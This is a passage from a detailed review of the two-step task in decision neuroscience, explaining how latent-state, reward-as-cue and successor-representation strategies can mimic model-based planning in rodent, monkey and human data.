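The agent starts undecided, at p = 0.5, and wins in *a*. That outcome has a probability of 0.8 if *a* is the better state and 0.2 if *b* is, so p rises to 0.8. Allowing for a swap lowers it to 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.788. The agent chooses A again, but a rare transition leads to *b*, where it wins nothing. If *a* is the better state, *b* fails to pay with probability 0.8, and if *b* is the better state, with probability 0.2. The new probability is

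0.788 × 0.8 / (0.788 × 0.8 + 0.212 × 0.2) = 0.94

After allowing for a possible swap, the probability that *a* is the better state is 0.92. A loss in *b* has strengthened the agent's preference for A just as a win in *a* would have, because both outcomes are four times as likely when *a* is the better state as when *b* is.

The agent has a fixed probability, 1 − ε, of picking the option that suits the more probable state. Otherwise it picks the other one. With ε at 0.188, the value that made its behaviour most like the planner's, it chooses A 81% of the time whether p is 0.92 or 0.52. The agent needs only the response that goes with each estimate and doesn't use any information about where A leads.

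Its lagged regression nevertheless looks like a planner's. In the reduced task, the planner's preference for A over B is

MB(A) − MB(B) = 0.6 × [V(*a*) − V(*b*)]

where 0.6 is the gap between the common and rare transition probabilities. A win in *a* raises this difference and so does a loss in *b*, while a loss in *a* and a win in *b* lower it. The same four events move the latent-state agent's estimate in the same directions. Older outcomes also count for less in both agents, though for different reasons. In the planner, each new outcome in a state partly overwrites the earlier ones. In the latent-state agent, an old outcome is weaker evidence because the probabilities may have swapped since.

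The two agents also switch choices about equally quickly. After a long run of evidence in favour of *a*, the latent-state agent's estimate levels off at about 0.97, and three losses in a row in *a* bring it below 0.5, so the agent switches to B. A planner with a learning rate of 0.5, and values of 0.9 for *a* and 0.2 for *b*, would also switch to B after three losses in *a*. When Akam and colleagues tuned both agents to win as often as possible, they found no significant difference in winnings.

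### Comparing the models' fits

Since the regressions cannot separate the planner from the latent-state agent, Akam and colleagues compared how well each model predicted the choices. They simulated 10 sessions of 10,000 trials from every agent and then fitted every model to every agent's choices by maximum likelihood. In both the original and the reduced task, each agent's own model fitted its choices best. The planner's model and the latent-state model also fitted each other's choices better than either of the two model-free learners did. The difference in fit between the planner's model and the latent-state model was small, particularly in the original task, but with so much data it was highly significant (P < 10⁻⁵).

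The latent-state and reward-as-cue models were hardest to tell apart on the reward-as-cue agent's choices (P = 0.027). The update equations suggest why. If the latent-state agent assumes that a swap happens on at least 20% of trials, p can never exceed 0.8 at the start of a trial. One contrary outcome divides the odds by four, so it always reverses the agent's preference. The latest outcome then decides every choice, and the agent follows the same four-row table as the reward-as-cue agent.

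Comparing models is harder with real data. Each simulated session was about 50 times as long as the original experiment, which had 201 trials. A real player's behaviour will not match any of the models exactly, so the comparison may favour whichever model's errors reduce its fit least. Players may also mix several strategies. Akam and colleagues therefore say it is an empirical question whether model comparison can separate planning from latent-state inference in any particular data set.

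They do think people might come to use such a strategy after long practice. In most experiments, a demanding second task reduces people's apparent planning in the two-step task. This interference disappeared in an experiment that gave people much more training. They may have become quicker at planning, or they may have stopped predicting where the options lead and begun to track which state was better, with a learned response to each possibility.

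### A stored table of destinations

The third agent does represent where its actions lead. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, studied agents based on the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. It is a stored table M that gives, for each starting point, how often the agent expects to visit every other state afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The agent also learns how rewarding each state is, and multiplies the two:

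value of s = sum over all states s′ of M(s, s′) × reward value of s′

In a long task, the successor representation saves a lot of computation because it already stores the result of chaining single-step predictions together, which a planner has to work out every time it chooses. The agent still responds at once when a reward changes, because it stores rewards separately from its predictions of where it will end up.

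In the two-step task there is only one transition to predict, and the value of A becomes

SR(A) = M(A, *a*) × V(*a*) + M(A, *b*) × V(*b*)

Each trial includes exactly one visit to a second-step state, so the expected number of visits to *a* after choosing A is the probability of reaching *a*, which is 0.7 in the original task. The expected number of visits to *b* is 0.3. These match the transition probabilities the planner uses, so SR(A) equals MB(A), and SR(B) equals MB(B). If the agent discounts later visits, SR(A) and SR(B) shrink by the same factor, and adjusting the sensitivity parameter can compensate for this.

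(The original task has two options in each second-step state. There, the equality requires the successor agent to take the better option's value as the value of the state, as the planner does. An agent that counted second-step actions instead of states would also give some weight to the worse option, in proportion to how often it had chosen it.)

The values also stay equal if both agents have to learn their tables from experience. Akam and colleagues' planner learns transition probabilities with this rule, in which X is 1 if the choice of A led to *a* and 0 if it led to *b*:

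P(*a* | A) ← P(*a* | A) + η[X − P(*a* | A)]

The learning rule that Russek and colleagues use for the successor representation moves the row for A toward the row for the state that the agent has just reached, here called x:

M(A, *a*) ← M(A, *a*) + η[M(x, *a*) − M(A, *a*)]

The trial ends in the second-step state, so M(x, *a*) is 1 if x is *a* and 0 if x is *b*. This equals X, so the two rules are identical. With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, one rare transition to *b* lowers the entry for *a* from 0.7 to 0.63 in both tables. Agents using the two rules will have the same values and choice probabilities on every trial if they start with the same table and learn at the same rate. No regression or model comparison based on two-step choices could distinguish them, even with unlimited data.

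### Changing the rewards or the connections

The successor agent can be distinguished from a planner only when a journey has several steps and something changes partway along. Russek and colleagues showed this in simulated mazes on a grid of 100 squares. In one simulation, the agent explored for 25,000 steps and then learned about a new reward by being placed on the rewarded square 20 times. It could immediately find the shortest path there from its usual starting point. In another, the agent learned a route to a reward, and the researchers then blocked the route with a wall. They let the agent discover the wall only from the square beside it. This changed the table's row for that square, but the rows for squares nearer the start still predicted a journey through the wall. Back at the start, the agent headed for the wall, whereas a planner would have taken the detour.

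Russek and colleagues note that many animal studies of detours do not test this. The animals discovered the blockage while walking from the usual starting point, so they could correct their predictions for the whole route as they went. The same group avoided this problem in experiments with people.

In the first experiment, 58 people played 20 short games. Each game had two starting pictures, each leading to a middle picture and then to a final picture with a reward. Once people had learned which starting picture was better, they saw more sequences, now beginning at the middle pictures. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes two kinds of change in these later sequences. In reward revaluation, the rewards at the ends of the two sequences swapped places. In transition revaluation, the rewards stayed where they were, but the connections between the middle and final pictures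 swapped. Both changes made the other starting picture the better one. Each occurred in eight games, and nothing changed in the other four. Participants then rated the two starting pictures again.

A planner should adjust fully to both the new rewards and the new connections. A model-free learner should adjust to neither, because it never saw the starting pictures again. A pure successor agent should adjust only to the new rewards. Researchers had traditionally taken adjustment to either change as a sign of model-based learning.

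People adjusted to both changes, but more to reward revaluation than to transition revaluation (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). This difference averaged about 0.4 of its standard deviation across people, compared with about 1.2 for the difference between transition revaluation and no change (t(57) = 9.05). Stored predictions can therefore explain part of the behaviour but not most of it. People also took longer to respond after transition revaluation than after reward revaluation, which would make sense if they were correcting a stored prediction by working through the connections. A mixture of a planner and a successor agent reproduced the pattern of ratings, but neither did alone.

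Learning new connections might simply be harder than learning new rewards. The second experiment tested this with 88 people who moved through the rooms of an online castle. It added a third condition, called policy revaluation, in which the least rewarding final room became the most rewarding. People had to learn only about a reward, but this should have changed which way they turned in the middle room, and so where their first move would lead, while a successor agent's stored predictions would still be based on the old turn.

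The odds that people switched to the better first move after policy revaluation were about half those after reward revaluation (p = 0.004). After transition revaluation, they were 45% as high as after reward revaluation (p = 0.003). The policy and transition conditions did not differ significantly. Difficulty in learning connections cannot explain the policy revaluation result, which considerably strengthens the case for stored predictions. As in the first experiment, people in both conditions did much better than a pure successor agent would, and their odds of switching were at least ten times those in a control condition where switching was unnecessary.

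These experiments tested choices after a single large change. Kahn and Daw (2025), in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models*, designed a task that measures both strategies as people learn from trial to trial. People again used a mixture of the two, in proportions that varied from person to person. Their use of the successor representation also shifted when changes to the task made that strategy more or less useful. How people learn the stored predictions is less clear. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, point out that researchers have often assumed the kind of learning rule given above without testing it against alternatives.

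### Reversing the transitions

Akam and colleagues proposed changing the two-step task itself so that fixed rules stop working. In a transition reversal, the option that usually led to *a* begins to lead usually to *b*, and the other way round. The reward probabilities go on changing independently. The correct choice then depends on two facts:

| Better second-step state | A usually leads to | Correct choice |
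|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | A |
| *b* | *a* | B |
| *a* | *b* | B |
| *b* | *b* | A |

Knowing which state is better is no longer enough to choose correctly. Across all the reversals, A is correct only half the time after a win in *a*. A slow reward-as-cue learner would therefore end up with nearly equal values for A and B in every row of its table and choose more or less at random. A faster learner could try to relearn the rule after every reversal, but it would have to learn each of the four rows separately from partly random outcomes.

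The latent-state agent does even worse at first. If it has correctly inferred that *a* is the better state, it continues to choose A after a reversal, even though A now usually leads to *b*. It could adapt by tracking the probabilities of all four situations in the table and learning a response to each. Akam and colleagues concede that this is possible, but it requires a much more complicated set of latent states, which combine where rewards have been with which options have led where. An agent could also infer the current transitions and use them to work out the better option, but that would be planning.

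The successor agent passes the test because the player experiences every changed transition from the first-step choice. The agent updates its table as fast as a planner that learns transitions. An experimenter could separate the two only by adding at least one more step to the task and letting the player discover a changed connection without passing through the start.

Transition reversals also change how planning appears in the data. In the original task, researchers can assume that a planner uses the same transition probabilities throughout. With reversals, a planner has to revise them after every trial. Suppose *a* is worth 0.75 and *b* 0.25, and the planner believes that A leads to *a* 80% of the time, so A is worth 0.65. It chooses A and arrives in *b*. If its learning rate for transitions is 0.5, it now expects A to lead to *a* only 40% of the time, and A's value falls to 0.45 even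 before the planner learns whether it has won.

A common transition instead makes the planner more likely to repeat its choice. When Akam and colleagues raised the planner's learning rate for transitions in the reduced task, the interaction coefficient fell and the separate effects of reward and transition grew. At the highest rates, both effects were well above the interaction. A researcher who uses reversals to exclude fixed rules therefore needs to look for a different sign of planning, or may miss real planners. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* reports that mice behaved radically differently with fixed and with reversing transitions.

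Akam and colleagues mention two other defences. Experimenters can limit training so that players have no time to discover the rules, though this also yields less data. They can also accept that choices may not show whether a player is planning, and look for evidence in brain activity, such as signals that predict the coming state.

### Whether these agents are model-free

Akam and colleagues wrote that their two agents show how model-free strategies can "masquerade as being model-based". The reward-as-cue agent fits that description well. Its only advantage over the direct reward learner is that it remembers how the last trial ended.

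The latent-state agent is harder to classify. Akam and colleagues define model-based learning by the use of a model that predicts the next state from the chosen action, and this agent has no such model. But they built a good deal of knowledge about the task into it: that one of two situations always holds, how often each second-step state is rewarded in each situation, and how likely a swap is. They also assumed that the agent had already learned how to respond to each situation, rather than simulating that learning. They acknowledge that the latent state "is a form of world model", which lets the agent approximate planning without simulating the consequences of its actions.

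The successor representation is even further from being model-free. Russek and colleagues write that even the version that learns its table with a model-free type of rule is "arguably not really model-free", since the table is itself a long-run model of transitions. In the two-step task, the agent computes an option's value at the time of choice from the states the option leads to and their current values, which is what model-based planning means in this task. The successor agent merely imitates a planner only in longer tasks, where it relies on a stored summary while a planner would combine single steps.

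Some researchers conclude that model-free learning and planning lie on a spectrum. A direct reward learner stores finished values, a successor agent stores predicted destinations and adds the rewards when it chooses, and a full planner works out both when it chooses. Russek and colleagues also simulated a successor agent that revises its stored predictions by replaying remembered transitions between decisions. With enough replay, it took the detour and solved the policy revaluation problem, as a planner would. With too little, it failed at both but could still adjust to a new reward.

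Akam and colleagues give an everyday example that also fits this view. A person who regularly travels from home to work might once have compared many routes, but now only checks whether it is rush hour and takes the route known to work best. This response is more sophisticated than a simple habit, and planning may have helped create it, but it is now stored, so the person doesn't need to consider any routes at the time.

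There is also a good case for keeping the distinction. Russek and colleagues chose tasks in which some agents can make the right choice without further experience and others cannot, whatever their learning rates. A successor agent without replay fails the detour problem at every parameter setting, so the difference is more than one of degree. Akam and colleagues accept the spectrum but still think it matters whether an agent predicts the state its choice will lead to. A commuter who has only stored routes for rush hour and quiet times cannot find a way around a closed bridge, while one who knows the map can.

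None of these agents shows that people or animals do not plan, but they do undermine the usual interpretation of the planning weight, w. Treating model-free learning and planning as ends of a spectrum does not solve the problem, because w does not measure an agent's position on that spectrum. The reward-as-cue agent belongs at the model-free end, but it switches after a rewarded rare transition. The hybrid model can explain that switch only by giving weight to its planner. In the two-step task, a successor agent would receive exactly the same w as a full planner.

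## Rats, mice and monkeys trained for thousands of trials

Animals can't be told the rules of the two-step task, so they have to learn them from rewards, usually over several weeks. This gives them many more chances than a person has in one session to find a strategy that works without planning. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton trained 18 mice for four to six weeks and analysed about 10,000 trials from each.

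With so many trials, a fixed rule is easy to learn. A mouse that tried both options equally would have about 1,250 outcomes for each of the eight values in the reward-as-cue agent's table. An average of that many outcomes typically differs from the true value by 0.014 through chance, about a sixteenth of the gap between the two options when the states are rewarded 80% and 20% of the time. In the original human experiment, chance variation would have obscured the gap.

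Each mouse also went through about 240 blocks, and the reward probabilities of the two states changed together from block to block. The mice could therefore learn that when one state gets better the other gets worse, which an animal must know to use a latent-state strategy.

Mice do shift toward this kind of inference in a simpler task. In *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task*, 18 mice moved between two sites, only one of which could give water at any time. A single reward proves that a site is active, so the rewards before it add no information. A mouse that stores a value for each site should tolerate more failures at a site that has given water many times. The mice did this in the first three days of training, but by days 10 to 12 the number of earlier rewards had less effect (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

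### What the animals' choices rule out

The rat task in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* resembles Akam and colleagues' reduced task and has the same probabilities. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, which makes either the left or the right outcome port available, and then receives either water or nothing at that outcome port. The reward probabilities reverse unpredictably, but the transition probabilities never change for a given rat.

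A direct reward learner can show a false interaction under such a schedule, so the researchers used a lagged regression. For each combination of transition and reward, they added up the weights over the earlier trials, and they combined the totals into a planning index:

planning index = (common, rewarded) + (rare, unrewarded) − (common, unrewarded) − (rare, rewarded)

The index was large and positive in every rat. A similar index of staying after wins and switching after losses was smaller, and its sign varied between rats.

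A model fitted to the choices of 20 rats combined several components, including one that learned from rewards alone and one that also took account of the transition. Removing the component that used the transition lowered the average probability that the model gave to the rats' actual choices by 3.1%. Removing the reward-only component lowered it by only 0.03%, which was not significant (p = 0.08).

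These results count against a direct reward learner and, because the planning pattern extended over several earlier trials, against a reward-as-cue rule as the whole explanation. They don't count against a latent-state strategy. The "model-based" component in the fits treats common transitions as certain and credits each reward to the choice port that usually leads to the outcome port where the rat got it. A rat would behave the same way if it kept a running score for each outcome port and had learned which choice port to use when the left outcome port scored higher.

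The absence of ordinary model-free learning is surprising, because devaluation experiments had suggested that long training turns planned actions into habits. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, the researchers suggested that rats may show less model-free behaviour than people because they receive more training. A latent-state strategy could explain this, because the response to each belief about the latent state would be as well practised as a habit but would look like planning in the analysis.

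Hasz and Redish (2018), in *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats*, kept more of the original task and found a mixture of model-based and model-free behavior. Seven rats ran 26,481 laps of a maze with two left-or-right turns. Each choice at the first turn led to one of two situations at the second turn 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, and sounds and pictures indicated which situation the rat was in. The rat always got food after a delay of 1 to 30 seconds, which drifted separately for each of the four outcomes. No single hidden variable describes four separate delays, so inferring which of two states is better would have helped less here.

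Hasz and Redish compared a planner, a model-free learner and a fixed mixture of the two, using a score that balances accuracy against complexity. The planner beat the model-free learner by 94 points, and the mixture beat the planner by another 69, where a difference of 7 is already considerable. However, the mixture's second-step learning rate was only about 0.0013. Even if a rat made the same choices on all 74 laps of an average session, the mixture's value for that outcome would move only about 9% of the way from its starting point to what the rat was experiencing.

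Hasz and Redish themselves call the learning rates "suspiciously low". They also noticed that some rats preferred particular feeders for days, whatever the delay, and none of the three models allowed for such preferences. The mixture's better score is therefore weak evidence that the rats used two ways of deciding. Because the comparison left out the imitating strategies, the score isn't evidence against them either.

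The rats' behaviour in the maze provided some evidence that did not depend on the models. Rats sometimes pause at a junction and look back and forth along the paths, which is called vicarious trial and error. In earlier recordings, hippocampal cells represented places away from the rat during these pauses. In this task, the more often rats had repeated the same pair of turns, the less they paused at the first junction (median correlation −0.21) and the more uniform their paths became (0.27). They paused more at the second junction after a rare transition. This suggests that they sometimes deliberated, but less once they had a routine, although a pause does not show what a rat is comparing.

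Monkeys have produced the highest planning weights. In *Combined model-free and model-sensitive reinforcement learning in non-human primates*, Miranda, Malalasekera and colleagues trained two rhesus monkeys for 15,585 and 14,664 trials. They kept the 70/30 transitions and the choice at the second step but used three outcomes: a large juice reward, a small one after a short delay, and nothing with a long delay. Each second-step option kept its outcome for five to nine trials, after which the outcome was redrawn at random and could stay the same.

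In a lagged regression, the reward-by-transition interaction was larger than the effect of reward alone in both monkeys and was still present five trials back. The hybrid model gave planning weights of 0.86 and 0.88. But when the researchers simulated the fitted model, its choices depended less on the most recent trial than the monkeys' choices did. They therefore added a term for how the last trial ended. After a high reward, the term favoured repeating the choice if the transition had been common and switching if it had been rare. After a medium or low outcome, it did the opposite. This version fitted better than all the others and left the planning weights unchanged.

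Miranda and colleagues describe the extra term as a sophisticated form of perseveration. It is also essentially a reward-as-cue rule. Such a rule would work well in this task because an option's outcome changes on only about one trial in ten, so a high reward usually means that the same option will give another. Older trials also affected the monkeys' choices, which shows that the monkeys were not relying on this rule alone. Miranda and colleagues call the rest of the behaviour "model-sensitive" instead of model-based because they did not try to distinguish planning from other ways of using the task's structure.

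### What silencing and recording add

Interfering with the brain might separate planning from latent-state inference if choices cannot. In the port task, researchers gave trained rats muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. Silencing either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, reduced the model-based influence on choices. The researchers presented the hippocampal result as the first direct causal evidence that this region supports planning. In several earlier tests, animals with hippocampal damage could still plan.

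The experiment shows that the rats' strategy depends on the hippocampus, but it doesn't identify the strategy. A planner might need the hippocampus to predict where each choice leads. A latent-state agent has to remember which port gave reward and carry its estimate of the latent state over to the next trial. If the hippocampus supports that memory, silencing it would also reduce the planning index. Because the transitions never changed, the rats could do well without using knowledge of them when choosing.

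In recordings, orbitofrontal neurons mainly represented the value of the outcome port the rat had just reached, so *Value representations* concludes that this area supports learning more than choice. Planners and latent-state agents both need to learn from what happens at the outcome port, so this result doesn't distinguish between them either.

Akam and colleagues trained mice on a version of the task with transition reversals, so knowing only which second-step state was better was not enough to choose well. Inhibiting the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobe, impaired the mice's use of transitions but not of rewards. The simple latent-state agent does not learn from transitions, so this result is better evidence of planning than the hippocampal one.

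But the more elaborate latent-state agent, which also infers where each option currently leads, would need the transitions too. Suppose it is 80% sure that A usually leads to *a*, and then chooses A and arrives in *b*. With 80/20 transitions, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence to

0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5

An animal that could not use the transition would miss this update, just as a planner would fail to correct its predictions. The inhibition therefore doesn't distinguish planning from this kind of inference, although the mouse would have to learn much more to use the inference.

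Recordings from single neurons might show an animal predicting the next state. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex* reports on 661 neurons in the two monkeys that Miranda and colleagues had studied. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex responded differently to common and rare transitions, and this difference lasted until the outcome. Around the time of the next choice, they also represented the combination of the previous choice, transition and reward, which the researchers interpret as a model-based computation.

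However, the previous choice and transition together determine which second-step state the monkey reached. The combined signal is therefore equivalent to a memory of that state and the reward received there, which is the same information a reward-as-cue agent uses.

Another signal, in a part of the striatum called the caudate, is harder to explain that way. After a common transition, it rose with the value of the chosen option. After a rare transition, it rose with the value of the unchosen option, which usually leads to the state the monkey had just reached. These neurons appear to link states with the options that lead to them. But the signal came after the choice, so it does not show that the monkey used the link to choose. The researchers acknowledge that their model-based signals may reflect predictions about hidden states that a model-free system then learns from.

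### Dopamine and the hidden state of the task

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues looked for a signal that would differ between the two strategies. Their mice chose between a left and a right port. Each choice led to one of two reward ports, upper or lower, 80% of the time and to the other 20% of the time, and these probabilities never changed. The reward probabilities at the upper and lower ports were 0.8 and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.5 and 0.5. A new block usually began soon after the mouse was choosing correctly about 75% of the time.

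The mice showed a strong reward-by-transition interaction, even with the "correct" predictor in the regression, and it lasted over several trials. But after an unrewarded trial, they were about equally likely to repeat their choice whether the transition had been common or rare. Neither the standard planner nor the standard latent-state agent predicts this, because both learn as much from a loss as from a win.

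The researchers therefore revised both models. They gave the planner different learning rates for good and bad surprises and let it forget the values of ports it had not visited. They made the latent-state agent treat wins at the two ports as different observations, but losses at either port as the same observation. Both revised models closely matched the mice's stay probabilities. Even with 181,323 trials, the researchers could not determine which strategy the mice were using, either by comparing the models or by combining them in a mixture.

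The two models do differ in what a reward at one port does to the expected value of the other. Suppose a mouse expects a reward half the time at each port and then wins at the upper one. A planner with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the upper port's value to 0.75 and leaves the lower port at 0.5. A latent-state agent that expects a swap on 2% of trials becomes 79% sure that the upper port is the better one. Its expected reward there rises to 0.67, and at the lower port it falls to 0.33, although the mouse has not been there. (The revised planner can forget the lower port's value, but this doesn't depend on whether the upper port paid.)

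Dopamine neurons respond when a cue indicates that a reward is more or less likely than expected, so their activity can reveal these values. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues measured this activity with light-sensitive indicators in the midbrain, where the cell bodies are, and in two parts of the striatum. A reward on the previous trial increased the dopamine response to a port's cue if that trial had led to the same port, and reduced it if that trial had led to the other port. The latent-state agent predicts this reduction, but the revised planner does not.

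This is good evidence that the mice had learned the link between the two ports' reward probabilities, but it does not show how they chose between left and right. A planner could use the same inference to estimate each port's value and then work out which choice would probably lead to the better one. The dopamine recordings support the latent-state agent's inference, but not its fixed response.

The researchers then tested whether dopamine causes the effect of rewards on later choices. In seven mice, they used light to activate dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials, either just after the first choice or when the outcome was announced. Five control mice received the same light but lacked the protein that makes neurons respond to it.

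Stimulation just after the choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial (p = 0.008). Stimulation at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. It neither reinforced the choice directly (p = 0.17) nor favoured whichever option usually led to the current port, as a reward would (p = 0.72). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 21 times as probable if stimulation had no effect as if it acted like a reward.

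The stimulation was working. The same mice repeatedly poked a port to receive it, and they started the next trial sooner when it came at the outcome. Inhibiting dopamine neurons in another seven mice also left their choices unchanged, although in a separate test it made them less likely to repeat the action they had just taken.

These results rule out the idea that the dopamine response to each reward changes the mouse's next choice, either by reinforcing the first-step option or by raising the value of the port. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues conclude that rewards affected the choices of these experienced mice by providing information about the state of the task. That conclusion is compatible with planning if the planner gets its port values from the inferred state.

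A simulation showed that a system can produce the planning pattern without planning. One network, which represented the frontal cortex, learned to predict the next event in the task. A second, which represented the basal ganglia, learned from rewards which action to take, given the current event and the first network's activity. After training, the researchers fixed all the connections, but the system still followed changes in reward because the first network's activity carried information about earlier outcomes from trial to trial. The system produced the planning pattern without using its predictions to compare the two options.

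The simulation also suggests why the timing of stimulation mattered. The researchers treated stimulation as a positive prediction error that strengthens the latest action in the situation where it was taken. If the animal's first choice is left, stimulation right after it makes the animal more likely to choose left again. Stimulation at the outcome instead strengthens an action such as poking the upper port when it is lit, which has no effect on the next choice between left and right.

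### Models that assume less about the strategy

Most of these analyses assume that an animal uses one fixed mixture of strategies throughout a session. Researchers reanalysed the data from the 20 rats in the port task with a model that let the mixture switch between three modes, which raised the average probability the model gave to the rats' choices by 1.15%. Rats typically began a session in a mode in which they tended to seek out the port they had not recently visited. They then moved into a mode in which the planning component had about twice as much weight (1.47 compared with 0.78), and later into one with more repetition and signs of less engagement. Learning from rewards alone had little weight in any mode.

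In the reanalysis, the researchers also looked for signs of a latent-state strategy. A rat that switched between two fixed responses, one for each port, might produce two modes with opposite side preferences that alternated as the rewards reversed, but the modes did not follow the reversals. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't rule out the strategy. The method could easily miss it because the model's planning component already shifts its preference when the rewards reverse, which may leave little for a change of mode to explain.

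They see the exploration at the start of sessions as further evidence that rats use transitions, because a rat has to pick the option that usually leads to the port it wants to visit. But when transitions are fixed, a rat following the rule "after visiting *a*, choose B" would also reach the other port most of the time.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained very small networks to predict each animal's next choice from its previous choice, the state it reached and the reward, rather than starting with a list of strategies. A network with two units carries only two numbers from one trial to the next, so researchers can plot how each kind of outcome changes the network's preference. They used data from four rats and ten mice tested with fixed transitions, and from the 17 mice in Akam and colleagues' experiment with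 reversals.

The small networks outperformed more than 30 existing models, including ideal Bayesian inference, at predicting choices. When transitions were fixed, they also revealed a pattern that none of those models produced. After a rare transition and a reward, a planner, a latent-state agent and a reward-as-cue agent all shift toward the other option. The networks fitted to several rats and mice instead moved toward having no preference. Ji-An and colleagues call this "reward-induced indifference", and it was stronger in animals that performed better (correlation 0.62, p = 0.008).

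The networks weakened an animal's existing preference, whichever option it favoured. This can look like the opposing effects of a planner and a direct reward learner, but if those effects simply cancelled out, the preference would stay the same. A hybrid model of the two, fitted to such choices, would still return a planning weight, even though neither of its parts produces this behaviour.

The networks also give an estimate of how many variables an animal tracks. When transitions were fixed, one or two variables were enough to predict most animals' choices, which fits either a latent-state agent with one belief or a planner with a value for each port. When transitions reverse, an animal needs at least two variables, one for which port is better and one for where the options currently lead. Ji-An and colleagues found that the best networks for individual mice had one to four units.

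If a network needs only one number to predict a mouse's choices, the mouse is probably not planning, although a larger network might have predicted them better with more data. A model-free learner was the best existing model of the mouse that Ji-An and colleagues use as their example in the reversal task. Reversals make it harder to succeed without planning, but they do not guarantee that every animal plans.

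## People who plan but are scored as partly model-free

People who always plan on the two-step task can receive a score that makes them look partly model-free. The planning component of the hybrid model assumes that each first-step option usually leads to one particular second-step state, and it learns as much from an outcome after a rare transition as after a common one. A person who plans with different beliefs about the task will sometimes respond to a reward in a way this component would never predict, and the fit can then account for the response only by giving weight to the model-free component. Daw and colleagues took the intermediate weights in their first experiment as a sign that people mix two strategies, and many later researchers did the same, so this error could affect much of what researchers have inferred about people from the task.

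Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare noticed the problem by accident, as they describe in a blog post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. They had designed a two-step task to study habits and found negative effects of reward, which neither model-free learning nor planning could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they rewrote the instructions as a story, an idea borrowed from a version for children. They expected this to reduce the confusion, but the signs of model-free learning unexpectedly disappeared.

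### Instructions that explain the rare transitions

Standard instructions describe abstract symbols and probabilities. In Feher da Silva and Hare's "magic carpet" version, the participant is a musician who earns gold coins by playing the flute for genies who live in lamps on two mountains. The musician travels on one of two carpets, each enchanted to fly to a particular mountain, but sometimes the wind there is too dangerous and the carpet lands on the other one. The wind explains the rare transitions and makes it clear that a diverted carpet still has the same usual destination. The story also explains why the rewards drift (the genies' interest in music changes) and why the options change sides on the screen (the musician puts the carpets down in different places). Another version used spaceships, and both kept the transition and reward probabilities of the original task.

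Forty-five people played, 21 with one story and 24 with the other. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a conference poster, compared their fitted planning weights with those from two experiments that used ordinary instructions:

| Version of the task | Median w | Range of the middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |
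| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Daw and colleagues' original | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Kool and colleagues' repetition of it | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |

In both story versions, the reward-by-transition interaction was 5.9 times as large as in Kool and colleagues' data. In the full study, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare conclude that people with better instructions show little or no simple model-free influence. *Active inference and the two-step task* later reanalyzed the same data and also found small effects of reward and large interactions.

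The comparison is across separate experiments, though, so the groups differed in more than their instructions. For example, Kool and colleagues recruited their participants online. The median weights in the story versions are also well below 1, but that alone does not show model-free learning. Because w cannot exceed 1, any error in estimating a pure planner's weight can only lower it.

The spaceship version tested this more directly by using several first-step pictures, some of which meant the same thing. A model-free learner stores a separate value for each picture, so a win should affect its next choice much less when the pictures change. Feher da Silva and Hare found that the effect of reward was similar in size whether or not the pictures changed. People must have used what the pictures meant to apply the earlier result to the new ones, which suggests they were planning with a mistaken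 model.

In Kool and colleagues' data, the reward effect was smaller when the first-step options had swapped sides since the last trial, even though an option's side did not affect where it led. Some participants may have believed that it did, but a habit of pressing the key that was last rewarded would produce the same pattern.

### Planning with a mistaken model

Feher da Silva and Hare simulated agents that always plan but misunderstand the task, to see how the misunderstanding would appear in the data. One agent learns from outcomes at a rate of 0.8 after a common transition and 0.2 after a rare one. A person might do this if they regarded rare transitions as flukes and paid little attention to what followed.

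Suppose both second-step states are worth 0.5, the sensitivity is 5 and the agent has chosen A. If a common transition leads to *a* and the agent wins, the value of *a* rises to 0.9. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 and B is worth 0.62, so the agent stays with probability 0.69. If a rare transition leads to *b* and the agent wins, the value of *b* rises only to 0.6. A is then worth 0.53 and B is worth 0.57, so the agent stays with probability 0.45.

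The agent never credits A with a win in *b*. But a win after a common transition strongly favours staying, while a win after a rare one only slightly favours switching. On average, the agent therefore stays more often after wins than after losses, which is the standard sign of model-free learning. In the regression, the reward coefficient is 0.30 and the interaction coefficient is 0.50. A hybrid player with a learning rate of 0.5, a λ of 1, a sensitivity of 6.2 and a planning weight of 0.81 would have exactly the same four stay probabilities.

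The other simulated agent believes that one first-step symbol is unlucky and halves the value of whatever it finds at the second step. If the unlucky symbol is A, the agent computes

MB(A) = 0.5 × [0.7 × V(*a*) + 0.3 × V(*b*)]

MB(B) = 0.3 × V(*a*) + 0.7 × V(*b*)

and its preference for B is the difference:

MB(B) − MB(A) = 0.55 × V(*b*) − 0.05 × V(*a*)

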